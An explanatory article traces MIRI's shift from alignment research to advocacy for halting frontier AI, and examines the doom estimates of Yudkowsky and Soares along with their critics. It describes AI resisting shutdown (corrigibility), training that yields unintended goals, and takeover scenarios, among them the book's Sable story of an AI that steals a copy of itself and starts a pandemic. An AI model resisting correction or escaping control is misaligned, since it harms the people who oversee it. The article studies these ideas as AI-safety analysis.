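# How MIRI's turn from technical research to public advocacy spread its founders' estimates of AI doom

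## MIRI, its founders and what their doom estimates mean

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from causing human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky started it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. For most of two decades its staff did technical research on how to make an AI more capable than people do what its makers intend. In 2023 and 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, and in September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both men think AI is far more likely to kill everyone than do most other researchers who have estimated the odds. It is unclear how many of the people who have heard them since the campaign began came to agree, and whether they were persuaded by the argument or by the standing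 of the people making it.

"The founders" here means Yudkowsky and Soares, who together set MIRI's outlook. Soares had no part in founding MIRI and was an engineer at Google until 2014.

On the podcast The Great Simplification, Soares defined intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world (*TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript*, 2025). Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans at every strategically important task, such as science, planning and persuasion. Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend. A doom estimate, often written p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or some similarly permanent catastrophe.

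### From speeding AI up to aligning it

MIRI was founded as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with nearly the opposite aim, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the founding assumption was that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky dropped that assumption after looking into what he then called the Friendly AI problem, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. The New Statesman (2025) divides his thinking into three stages: delight at the prospect of superhuman minds, a period when he thought malign AI was possible but could be aligned, and his present pessimism. The first change took about three years. The second took much longer, and MIRI's own research record contributed a good deal to it.

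From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly built communities, one around Yudkowsky's essays on human reasoning and a wider one of people worried about threats to humanity's survival. In 2013 it took its present name and moved to what it called agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. One such problem is corrigibility, or how to design an agent that lets its operators correct it or shut it down. This is hard because an agent can't reach its goal once it is off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to resist being switched off. Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues wrote a workshop paper on corrigibility in 2015, which the wiki article *Nate Soares* lists among his publications.

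By 2017 MIRI's leaders had become more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and they shifted their main effort to new, engineering-heavy research directions. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this push "has, at this point, largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI continued to support both the 2017 programme and agent foundations research on a smaller scale through 2021 and 2022.

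MIRI said its primary reason for pessimism was that humanity's technical understanding of alignment fell far short of what the task would probably require, and that nobody, MIRI included, had made much progress. A reader who commented on the 2024 update thought MIRI was too quick to infer from this lack of progress that the problem was extremely hard. By that reader's rough count, only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches, many of them with similar background assumptions. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether for much the same reason, and then special relativity arrived suddenly. This seems a fair objection to treating MIRI's failure as proof of extreme difficulty, but it is weaker support for expecting a breakthrough in time. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence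 (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board) was nine years away.

### Conditional and overall estimates

When someone gives a probability of doom, the figure may or may not already allow for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence. A conditional estimate leaves that chance out: it is the probability of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence with present methods. An overall estimate is the probability of catastrophe all told. If one ignores disasters from weaker AI and from superintelligence built in some other way, the two are related by a multiplication:

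overall estimate = chance that someone builds superintelligence × conditional estimate

Suppose, using invented figures, that two people think there is an 80% chance that someone builds superintelligence, and that an internationally enforced halt to frontier AI development would cut that chance to 20%. They disagree only about what happens after superintelligence is built.

| | Conditional estimate | Overall, no halt | Overall, with halt | Reduction |
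|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 95% | 76% | 19% | 57 points |
| Second person | 20% | 16% | 4% | 12 points |

The halt removes three quarters of the risk in both cases, so both people gain from it. But the first person gains almost five times as much, which matters if the halt also has drawbacks, such as delayed medicines or the intrusive inspections needed to enforce it. If both people judged those drawbacks to be as bad as a 20-point rise in the risk of catastrophe (also an invented figure), the first would still want the halt and the second would oppose it.

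Quite different beliefs can also produce the same overall figure. The first person's estimate under a halt is 19%. A third person would reach about the same figure by thinking that superintelligence was 80% likely and that, if it were built, the chance of doom would be 24%. The third person would probably put money into alignment research and testing, while the first would put most of it into making sure the halt held.

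Yudkowsky has made a version of this complaint in the post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. He objects that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the probability given a particular course of action, and that people who give the same number may have wildly different models. He adds that most people lack the training in calibration to express such a number meaningfully, and that he doesn't force his own mind to think in those terms. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

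Readers of the post on p(doom) discussed a narrower quantity, the probability of doom "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques". One reader objected that this figure could drastically overstate the real danger, because developers will use whatever techniques exist by then, not present ones, and much of the dispute is about whether those will be good enough. The founders' own wording partly addresses this objection. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes their book's claim as covering superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". That wording includes methods descended from today's, but it doesn't specify how much a method can change before the claim no longer applies.

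### What Yudkowsky has said

Most of Yudkowsky's darkest statements contain no number. In late 2021 he wrote, in a discussion that MIRI later quoted, "I consider the present gameboard to look incredibly grim". He saw no way out through hard work alone, but he thought people could prepare for a "miracle", meaning some way in which his picture of the problem turned out to be wrong.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He opened the post by writing that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard", and called survival unattainable. Kraus recounts that the post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke. The pessimism was real, though, and two months later Yudkowsky repeated both the assessment and the language of dignity in earnest.

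The post also argued, as the reply *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* restates it, that the right aim is to maximise the log odds of humanity's survival. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and their base-2 logarithm measures them in bits. Raising the chance of survival from 50% to 67% doubles the odds, which adds one bit, and raising it from 1% to 2% also adds about one bit. Work can therefore look worth doing even to a person who expects to lose, because this scale counts doubling small odds as much as doubling large ones. The two gains are far from equal in lives expected to survive, since the first adds 17 percentage points to the chance of survival and the second adds one. The reply did not dispute the scale, but objected that "dying with dignity" sounded demotivating and depressing, and would make at least some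 people worse at raising the odds.

Yudkowsky (2022) made his fuller case on 5 June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of 43 reasons to expect disaster. He set a very low bar for success, counting an AI as aligned if it carried out some enormous, world-protecting task and left any survivors at all. He would accept a system with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people, since he thought that anyone who got that far could get the risk under 5% with slightly more effort. But he considered any result better than near-certain death for everyone to be out of reach.

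Yudkowsky attributed most of the danger to what he calls the first critical try. Engineers can test a weak AI, watch it fail and fix it, because the failure kills nobody, but they cannot do this with an AI strong enough to kill everyone. Alignment methods developed on weak systems therefore have to work the first time on strong ones, under conditions quite unlike those of the tests. He also saw a time limit. Because computer chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, he expected about five other developers to be able to destroy the world within a couple of years of the leading one. He still considered alignment possible in principle, and wrote that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

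A reader responding to *AGI Ruin* pointed out that many alignment researchers expect dangerous AI to emerge gradually from harmless AI, with no project gaining a vast lead and with smaller failures coming first that people can learn from. If they are right, the first critical try is less dangerous, because experience with slightly weaker systems would carry over to slightly stronger ones. This disagreement about gradualness seems to explain much of the gap between Yudkowsky's conditional estimate and other people's.

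*AGI Ruin* gives no single probability for doom, though its phrase "roughly certain" is clear. Yudkowsky's best-known number comes from a conversation. Kevin Roose opened a September 2025 *New York Times* profile, which DT Next ran as *DoomsdAI*, by recalling that when they first met, Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him. The remark has no condition attached, so it reads as an overall estimate. Taken literally, it is extreme even for Yudkowsky. An overall estimate multiplies the chance that someone builds superintelligence by the chance that it then kills us, and the product can't be larger than either number. He would therefore have to be at least 99.5% sure that someone will build superintelligence, which leaves almost no chance that a halt would work. It may be safer not to take the figure literally, since it is a journalist's retelling of a remark at a first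 meeting and Yudkowsky says he avoids thinking in such numbers.

### What Soares has said

Soares talks about probabilities more readily, and usually states the condition they depend on. In October 2026, on a podcast with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, he compared his confidence to watching someone play chess against Magnus Carlsen. He was sure of the result but couldn't name the piece that would deliver checkmate (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). The comparison assumes that a hostile superintelligence already exists. On whether things have to come to that, Soares told Thompson, "I don't think it's inevitable."

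Soares also gave his clearest number on the podcast. Thompson asked whether he saw a more than 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years. Soares replied that it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point". This overall estimate depends on both how dangerous he thinks superintelligence is and how soon he expects it. For it to exceed 50%, he must put both his conditional estimate and the chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years above 50%. Someone who thought superintelligence was just as deadly but twenty years away would give a very low ten-year figure.

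Thibault Spirlet's Business Insider article, which appeared in Russian as ИноСМИ's *Подсчитано* (2026), reported Soares's answer alongside two others. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade at 10%, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put it above 10%. The Russian headline, which translates as "Calculated: risk of humanity's death from AI exceeds 50%", dropped the ten-year limit and presented Soares's answer as a calculation. He had offered it in conversation as an impression and described no calculation.

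A year earlier he had used a longer window, of about eighteen years. RNZ's *Feature interview* (2025), from New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported him as saying it was a good bet that a person born that day would sooner die from something AI does than finish high school. The later remark may mean that he had come to expect catastrophe earlier, but "more than 50%" sets only a minimum, so his view could have been the same both times.

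Not everyone at MIRI shares these estimates. A staff member answering comments on MIRI's 2024 update wrote that Soares had never, as far as they knew, flatly called alignment extremely difficult the way Yudkowsky had, and that some colleagues were much more optimistic than Soares. Estimates vary even more outside MIRI. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. That assumption is fairly close to the founders' assumption that AI is built with present methods, so most of their disagreement with Dalrymple must be about how dangerous those methods are.

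### How these views reached newcomers before 2023

Before 2023 MIRI aimed its outreach mainly at people who might do technical work. MIRI's official history lists the main forms this took. Yudkowsky's blog posts of 2006 to 2012, on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, led to the community blog LessWrong and later became a book. MIRI co-founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI and other emerging technologies. From 2013 it ran workshops that brought researchers from different backgrounds to alignment problems, and its MIRIx programme paid for groups around the world to run their own. Between 2010 and 2015 Yudkowsky also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel in which Harry uses facts and logic to defeat Voldemort. The New Statesman put its length at 661,619 words. Because the novel was about reasoning, it probably introduced readers to Yudkowsky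 before they encountered his views on AI.

People who joined the field encountered MIRI's views in conversation. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI published long dialogues between its staff and other alignment researchers, and it helped set up a shared workspace for other groups concerned with AI risk, including Redwood Research. The essays have also been used for teaching. An introductory course lists *AGI Ruin* among its resources, and AI Safety Fundamentals has made a recording of it.

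Yudkowsky did not want readers to take the list in *AGI Ruin* on trust. He wrote that reading it could not make anyone a core alignment researcher, and that he had little hope of real alignment work from people who had waited for someone else to give them a persuasive argument. He wanted people who could have written the list themselves, unprompted. Yet he also asserted in the essay that every existing plan for survival fails as soon as he points out its flaws, and that after two decades he was still the only person able to write such a list. A newcomer who believed that had a strong reason to defer to him, adopting his conclusion without checking the reasons for it.

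## Why MIRI put advocacy first and how it planned to speak

MIRI had no main line of work in 2021 and 2022. Soares had given up on the 2017 research push, and the staff spent the two years looking for better plans, debating with other researchers and writing up their views. In an October 2023 leadership announcement, Soares recalled that morale had been low and that he hadn't seen many hopeful paths. By then MIRI had changed course, and Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in 2023, explained why in its January 2024 strategy update.

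Bourgon wrote that MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hopeful that governments would stop the race to superintelligence. Until 2023, MIRI had put far more hope in alignment, despite so little progress there, because the obstacles to an enforceable international agreement seemed so obvious. Bourgon still wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

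MIRI's decision to put advocacy first follows fairly directly from Yudkowsky and Soares's high conditional estimate. MIRI thought it could do almost nothing in the time available to make superintelligence less deadly, so the remaining option was to try to stop anyone from building it. A staff member answering readers of the update wrote that without the premise that alignment would not be solved in time, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". Someone who thinks researchers have a decent chance of solving alignment therefore has much less reason to follow MIRI into advocacy.

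Yudkowsky and Soares also had an unusual idea of what a halt was for. Both thought that humanity should enhance human minds before attempting alignment, for instance by running copies of human brains on computers, and leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted. A halt that lasted until then would be long, and MIRI has spoken of decades. But MIRI still said it would be an enormous tragedy if nobody ever built superintelligence.

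### The events of 2023

Some of the evidence behind the shift was technical. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models that powered ChatGPT, impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, and these staff concluded that an AI able to destroy the world might need few or no further algorithmic advances. The rest of the evidence came from how people outside the field reacted to MIRI's case.

In February 2023 Yudkowsky, who had time for podcasts because he was on sabbatical, went on Bankless, a show about cryptocurrency. The hosts abandoned their agenda partway through, after he told them that everyone was going to die and that a good outcome would look like him being wrong. In a warning recorded to run before the episode, one host said he wanted to refute some of what he had heard but didn't know enough to disagree with any of it. He compared the experience to hearing from an honest doctor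 that an illness is terminal. Patients mostly take a doctor's word for this, so he is a fairly clear case of a listener who was shaken by a conclusion but felt unable to judge the reasons for it.

The following month TIME published Yudkowsky's article "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". An open letter had just asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought a pause would be better than nothing, but he refused to sign the letter because he believed it understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected everyone on Earth to die if someone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current circumstances, and he called this "the obvious thing that would happen".

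He proposed that governments shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI, and cap the computing power that anyone could use for a training run. They would lower the cap as algorithms improved, and would exempt neither governments nor militaries. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of a nuclear exchange. Two days later he added a note denying that he had called for nuclear first strikes. In it he also wrote that he didn't expect governments to adopt any of these proposals, and that he expected "we all die".

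The little hope in the article came from his friends, who had told him that people outside the industry, when they first heard of extinction risk, tended to say that maybe nobody should build such a thing. He found this saner than the responses he had heard in twenty years of arguing with people inside the industry.

MIRI took the reception of the article as a good sign. It was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. Harlan Stewart added in the April 2024 MIRI newsletter that it had led to "some concerned questioning" at a White House press briefing. The questioner, Peter Doocy of Fox News, cited a MIRI expert as predicting that "literally everyone on earth will die". The room laughed, according to Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling About Slaughter*. The traffic shows that many people opened the article. Researchers have since tested how reading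 it affects people's views, but MIRI had no such tests when it made its decision.

Bourgon also cited public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and by Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and a one-sentence statement that hundreds of AI scientists and public figures signed in 2023. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind also signed it and went on building frontier AI. Someone who put the chance of doom at 2% could honestly have signed, so the statement is good evidence that the subject had become respectable, but not that the signers shared MIRI's numbers or wanted a halt.

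The last event was a Senate forum on long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios", which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held on 6 December 2023. Bourgon was one of sixteen people invited. Schumer began by asking everyone present for their p(doom), and Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this level of interest at the start of the year. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reports, less encouragingly, that the answers were "all over the place", that some people declined to give one, and that Schumer told reporters some participants were less alarmed than he had expected. In his prepared remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer had said that the goal was not to cause panic, and that in most applications AI was not as inherently dangerous as nuclear power or bioengineering.

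By the end of 2023 MIRI had good reason to think that powerful people would now listen, but much less evidence that they would agree. That may have been enough for MIRI to choose advocacy, since the alternative was a research programme it had almost no hope in.

### New priorities, new leaders and a dissent

The January 2024 update set three objectives:

- Policy: make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, until people understand it far better and can keep it out of reckless or malicious hands.
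- Communications: explain MIRI's view of the situation to a broad audience, especially where speaking up would help make a subject normal to discuss.
- Research: keep funding a range of projects, including alignment research and work that supports the first two aims.

Bourgon wrote that policy and communications would probably rank above research. Communications was a means to the policy goal. MIRI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which restricts its political work, so it planned to cooperate with organisations that were freer to campaign.

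MIRI's leadership had changed before the update came out. Bourgon, who had run its daily operations for years, took over the top job from Soares on a trial basis in February 2023 and formally in June. Soares became president and continued to help set strategy. Yudkowsky became chair of the board, which MIRI said reflected "the de facto reality that his views get a large weight" in its direction. The three men disagreed about which technical research was promising, so the board gave each of them a separate research budget. Yudkowsky and Soares kept their influence over MIRI's outlook, and a manager was now in charge of presenting it to the public.

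MIRI also hired two senior managers. Gretta Duleba, a former Google engineering manager who had since worked as a relationship counsellor, led communications. Lisa Thiergart, a computer scientist, led research. She disagreed with the new ranking firmly enough that MIRI printed her dissent as a footnote to the update.

Thiergart accepted that work on communications and policy could help in the short term, but she thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage over the medium and long term. She wanted to hire more people for empirical work. She also disagreed with MIRI's plan to address the public with what she called philosophical arguments. She thought the case for AI risk most lacked strong technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments and addressed to government scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at the AI labs. She expected influencing labs and building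 a scientific consensus to achieve more in the next one to three years than hoping for substantial regulation.

Her plan would also have changed how MIRI's views spread. A regulator can have an adviser check an experiment or a proposed safety standard, but a member of the public who hears a philosophical argument on a podcast can judge little beyond whether it sounds right and whether the speaker seems trustworthy. But MIRI had spent years trying to convince researchers, with modest results, and a consensus that takes a decade to form would come too late if AGI is nine years away, as MIRI's researchers had estimated in their poll.

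MIRI did part of what she asked. In spring 2024 it set up a team for technical governance, which is research on how limits on AI could be specified, monitored and enforced. The team began with Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and planned to grow to between five and eight people by the end of the year. Alignment research shrank, and the agent foundations team later left MIRI.

### The communications strategy of May 2024

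Duleba published the communications strategy on 29 May 2024. Under its first heading, "The Objective: Shut it Down", MIRI said its aim was to convince the major powers to stop the development of frontier AI worldwide. Duleba wrote that MIRI wanted "to shatter" the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without seeming extreme, rather than just shift it.

She expected an ordinary bill on AI risk to end up too weak to matter, because politicians form coalitions by trading concessions. She thought the only way to avoid this was for politicians to understand for themselves that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, "including their children". Yudkowsky had ended his TIME article on almost the same point, and the strategy reads largely as a plan to make spreading that article's message MIRI's daily work.

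MIRI also had a smaller request, which it called the off-switch. Governments and labs would set up the legal powers, controls on computing hardware and procedures needed to halt dangerous AI development, without yet deciding to use them. The January update had described this as the best goal to pursue while there was no political will for a full moratorium.

Bourgon (2023) had described the hardware part to the senators in some detail in *Written statement*. He proposed a registry of the location, ownership and use of advanced AI chips, more money to enforce export controls, and research on how to verify whether a cluster of computers is being used for AI. He also wanted the government to explore an alliance that would confine frontier hardware to a limited number of monitored sites. The off-switch is the part of MIRI's programme that depends least on its doom estimates, because senators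 who doubt that AI will kill anyone could still support a chip registry, for instance to stop smuggling.

The main audience was policymakers and their staff. Since some of them lack the background to check claims about AI, Duleba also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience. The general public mattered because elected politicians want to please voters. She did not expect to win over a supermajority of recognised AI experts and didn't think MIRI had to, which was a departure from Thiergart's approach. If politicians can't judge the claims and most experts don't endorse them, politicians have to rely on someone else's judgement. MIRI was offering its own and that of the advisers it could convince.

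Several people had told Duleba that MIRI should be more diplomatic, stay within the Overton window and save up its credibility. She gave three reasons for ignoring them:

- Plenty of organisations already took the pragmatic approach. Many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private, she wrote, and gave a watered-down message in public, which left nobody at the candid end.
- Audiences are numb to ordinary politics and know when someone is manipulating them.
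- MIRI's request was so large that only the full message could motivate anyone to grant it. She considered this probably the most important reason.

The third reason is the hardest to dismiss, because asking for a worldwide halt while claiming a 5% risk would make little sense, at least to most audiences. The first reason depends on private conversations that outsiders can't check, though Yudkowsky had made the same claim about AI researchers in TIME. Duleba accepted that bluntness might get MIRI "discounted or uninvited in the short term", and she thought it very likely that MIRI was making some mistakes. Some readers feared a more lasting loss of credibility if alignment went well.

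She sorted what MIRI would produce into "rock" and "wave". Rock content stays useful for years, like a website or a book. Wave content responds to the news and is soon forgotten, like a television interview or a social media post. She imagined a person who hears about AI risk on a talk show, looks MIRI up, reads the website or a book, becomes more worried, and then subscribes to a newsletter that keeps them thinking about the subject. She saw work to do at almost every point in this cycle, but thought MIRI should start with rock content, where effort would achieve the most. MIRI was considering a new website for newcomers, "a short, powerful book for general audiences", and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out.

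Duleba also said her team would not organise protests or other grassroots campaigns, though some staff took part in protests as individuals. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities either, because, she explained, others did this better and the most worrying abilities can't be demonstrated until it is too late. Nor would the team try to increase Yudkowsky's fame or reach. She wrote that MIRI was already short of his time, energy and endurance, and would like to invest in a spokesperson "who is not Eliezer".

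### How the plan would spread Yudkowsky and Soares's estimates

Duleba wanted her first few hires to write extremely well, to use only valid arguments and to share MIRI's perspective. She admitted that hardly anyone met all three conditions. She hoped to hire good writers later and train them in MIRI's views, because she thought it was easier to explain AI risk to a good writer than to teach writing to someone who already agreed with MIRI.

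Her hires included Mitchell Howe, who had taught high-school English for nineteen years. In MIRI's *Communications in Hard Mode*, published in late 2024, Howe recalled donating to MIRI's predecessor and volunteering for it before becoming a teacher, and then making sure that students and colleagues knew at least one person who was openly alarmed about AI. Most campaigning organisations hire people who already share their views, and MIRI could hardly promise candour from a writer who privately disagreed. But hiring this way meant that few of the people writing MIRI's explanations were likely to put the chance of doom at, say, 20%, or to notice where a reader who did would stop being convinced.

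MIRI's refusal to dilute its message also meant that its audience would hear Yudkowsky and Soares's view at close to full strength, whereas an organisation that negotiates its public position with allies ends up somewhere near their average. Howe described the rule as asking for what MIRI thinks necessary, "no more, no less", and never making an opening bid. MIRI's writers were also supposed to express their uncertainty and to sound exactly as alarmed as the situation warranted, which in practice they judged by MIRI's own estimate. In one sentence, Howe's essay puts the claim that powerful AIs built with existing methods will pursue goals incompatible with human survival alongside the facts that water flows downhill and that enough enriched uranium goes critical. Few people outside MIRI would consider all three equally certain, but the sentence expresses no uncertainty.

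MIRI's official statements from these years rarely put a number on doom. They carried the estimates in words, and the conditions attached to the words varied:

| Statement | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | Someone builds superhuman AI in roughly current circumstances | Everyone on Earth dies, as "the most likely result" |
| Bourgon, November 2023 | Someone builds smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment | Extinction, as "the most likely outcome" |
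| MIRI, end of 2024 | Governments do not suspend frontier AI research | An extinction-level catastrophe, "extremely likely" |

The first two are conditional estimates, while the third is an overall estimate for a world without a halt, which makes it the boldest of the three. A reader could easily miss the difference. "Most likely" can also mean anything from about half to near-certainty, so two people who both believed Bourgon might infer quite different probabilities.

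MIRI's third channel was its sympathisers. Duleba wrote that the best help anyone could give was to make AI risk a normal subject. She asked people who had kept quiet about it to try talking to friends and family, find out what questions they had and where they got stuck, and "help them through those stuck places". Howe made a similar request, but first told readers to look hard at the problem for themselves. In 2026 MIRI gave away 1,000 electronic copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and suggested sending a copy to a friend or loved one.

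In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) reported a sense that people were more receptive when they heard about the problem through channels they already trusted. When that channel is a friend, this could be because the friend has the patience to answer objections or because a friend is harder to dismiss. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, and only the first gives the listener better reasons. In her instructions to sympathisers, Duleba treated a listener's doubts as something to help them past. She did not say what to do if a doubt was well founded, but she did ask people to report what happened in these conversations, including where MIRI's material fell short.

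### Putting MIRI on trial

Duleba did want very technical people to look for errors. She wrote that discussions with them were important for "putting ourselves on trial", and that only they could hold MIRI to a high standard. In the same passage she called them MIRI's biggest advocates, the most deeply persuaded and the most likely to convince others, so MIRI was hoping to find its critics and its best recruits in the same group.

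When MIRI posted the strategy on LessWrong, Matthew Barnett, who had followed its arguments for years, praised its honesty in the comments but rejected its conclusion. As he understood it, several people at MIRI put the chance of doom this century above 80% if there was no global pause, while he put it below 20%. He complained that MIRI's case relied on analogies and rarely produced a new prediction about anything that would happen before the catastrophe, which made it look unfalsifiable. He thought it premature to shut down a whole field on that basis.

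Others answered that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, people can predict that a strong chess program will beat a human without being able to predict its moves. Barnett replied that the comparison assumes most of what is in dispute, such as that a future AI will be a single agent playing against all of humanity in a contest that only one side can win. Another reader pointed out that people who expected Covid-19 to infect millions within five months also had expectations about the second month. On that view, a correct theory of doom should make some predictions about the years before doom.

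The most useful reply came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who held a milder version of MIRI's views. He thought literal extinction was less than 50% likely, but that something about as bad was more likely than not. He argued that "unfalsifiable" is a claim about a pair of theories. If a theory of doom and a theory of no doom predict the same observations until it is too late, waiting can't test either one, and the optimist has the same problem as the pessimist. The right question about MIRI was whether it avoided specific predictions more than other people did. Kokotajlo thought it did better than the average intellectual and worse than some others who worry about AI, and he suspected he and Barnett both had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky.

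Kokotajlo's point answers the charge that the theory cheats, but it doesn't help lay readers much. If no observation before the end can show which of the two views is right, they have to judge the argument itself or defer to experts, who disagree.

Yudkowsky has continued to debate technical critics in person. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a 90-minute debate at a research conference in August 2026 between him and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution and formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute. Yudkowsky proposed that current human institutions cannot align superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

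### What MIRI did with the plan

The first year went slowly. Mitchell Howe reported in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that the team had grown from two people to five by the end of April, and that some of them were disappointed by how little they had published. The new website missed its 2024 launch dates because of trouble with web developers, changes of strategy and, above all, the difficulty of writing the text. A reader of MIRI's end-of-year update complained that it contained barely any details of what MIRI had done. A member of the communications team conceded this and said it was reasonable for donors to wait.

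MIRI had hired for agreement, and its staff agreed about AI and the need for a halt, but not about how to persuade people. By spring 2024 Duleba had concluded that differing ideas about the audience were a major obstacle to finishing anything. Senior staff knew the many ways clever people misread MIRI's arguments, while the new writers were used to explaining hard ideas to ordinary people. Each group doubted that the other's approach would work. Duleba held long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI, and a colleague tried services for rapid message testing. Howe described the results as hypotheses that still needed testing.

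MIRI eventually produced all three pieces of rock content. The website opened quietly around the turn of the year with a long explainer, *The Problem* (2024). *The Problem* now gives the view of MIRI's research scientists that smarter-than-human AI built this decade will result in "an unprecedented catastrophe". The book followed in September 2025, with a large online supplement and a draft treaty. In a job advertisement that December, MIRI wrote that the communications team's single goal for the year had been to make the book launch go well.

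MIRI's budget reflected its new priorities. For 2026 it projected spending about $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research. Most of its governance work counts as research, so alignment can have had only a small share. MIRI's first fundraiser in six years fell short of its $6 million target, which included $1.6 million in matching funds. It brought in just over $1.8 million, securing the full match.

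MIRI was slower to find out whether any of this changed minds. Duleba had written in May 2024 that the effectiveness of interviews and articles was hard to measure. Nineteen months later, MIRI was still advertising for someone to assess which arguments worked. Its evidence that the book had made an impact was media mentions, conversations with friends and strangers, and remarks by members of Congress that the book had affected their thinking. The advertisement described the aim for 2026 in terms of reach, as getting "the MIRI worldview in front of as many eyes as possible".

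The plan to rely less on Yudkowsky worked only in part. All three media appearances that Howe picked out from 2024 were Yudkowsky's, and at the end of that year Duleba gave up managing the team to work with him. In 2025 MIRI counted Yudkowsky and Soares among the roughly seven full-time members of its communications staff, and reported that millions of people had viewed their interviews and appearances. More people shared the work with policymakers, and Bourgon, Soares and the technical governance researchers did most of it. Bourgon also sits with retired generals and former officials on a committee about AI and nuclear command, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Executive Committee*. In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) recommended clips of Soares at a CNBC summit for chief executives and Bourgon on Fox News. Soares, the most prominent of MIRI's other speakers,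 had written the book with Yudkowsky, so audiences who heard both men were not getting two independent opinions.

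## The book's argument and whether it supports near-certainty

People who hear Yudkowsky or Soares in an interview get the conclusion and perhaps two or three of the reasons. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets out the whole argument in 233 pages, by the count in Transformer's *Book Review*, and leaves many of the complications to an online supplement. MIRI's free essay *The Problem* makes much the same case. The book's best-informed critics mostly accept that superintelligence could kill everyone, but they dispute how sure anyone can be that it would.

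### The case, premise by premise

Yudkowsky and Soares begin by arguing that AI will not stop at the human level. MIRI's essay illustrates this with the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Transistors can also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and connecting more chips is sometimes enough to give an AI ten times the computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares give no date for superintelligence, but they expect someone to build it eventually because companies are trying to and no law of physics prevents it.

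Engineers will train such an AI rather than write it line by line. Kraus, whose Lawfare review quotes the book at length, explains that engineers arrange billions of numbers into a repetitive structure, and a fairly simple procedure then adjusts the numbers for months while processing trillions of words. The resulting AI works, but nobody can tell what it will do by reading the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AIs as "grown, not crafted". They compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

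They also think that training an AI to succeed trains it to want things. They use "want" in a sense that doesn't involve feelings, so a chess program wants to win if it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning. But training may not produce the wants the developers intended. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, and people ended up craving ice cream. An AI trained to be helpful and honest could likewise acquire aims that produce helpful answers during training but very different behaviour once it has more options.

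Yudkowsky and Soares argue that hardly any of these possible aims would include keeping people alive. An AI can pursue almost any goal better with more energy and materials, and with nobody around to switch it off or build a rival. It would be no more likely to fill the future with flourishing people than people are to build their houses from a prime number of stones. They think humanity would do about as well in a conflict with it as a cavalry regiment from 1825 would against a modern army. They spend three chapters on a story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic.

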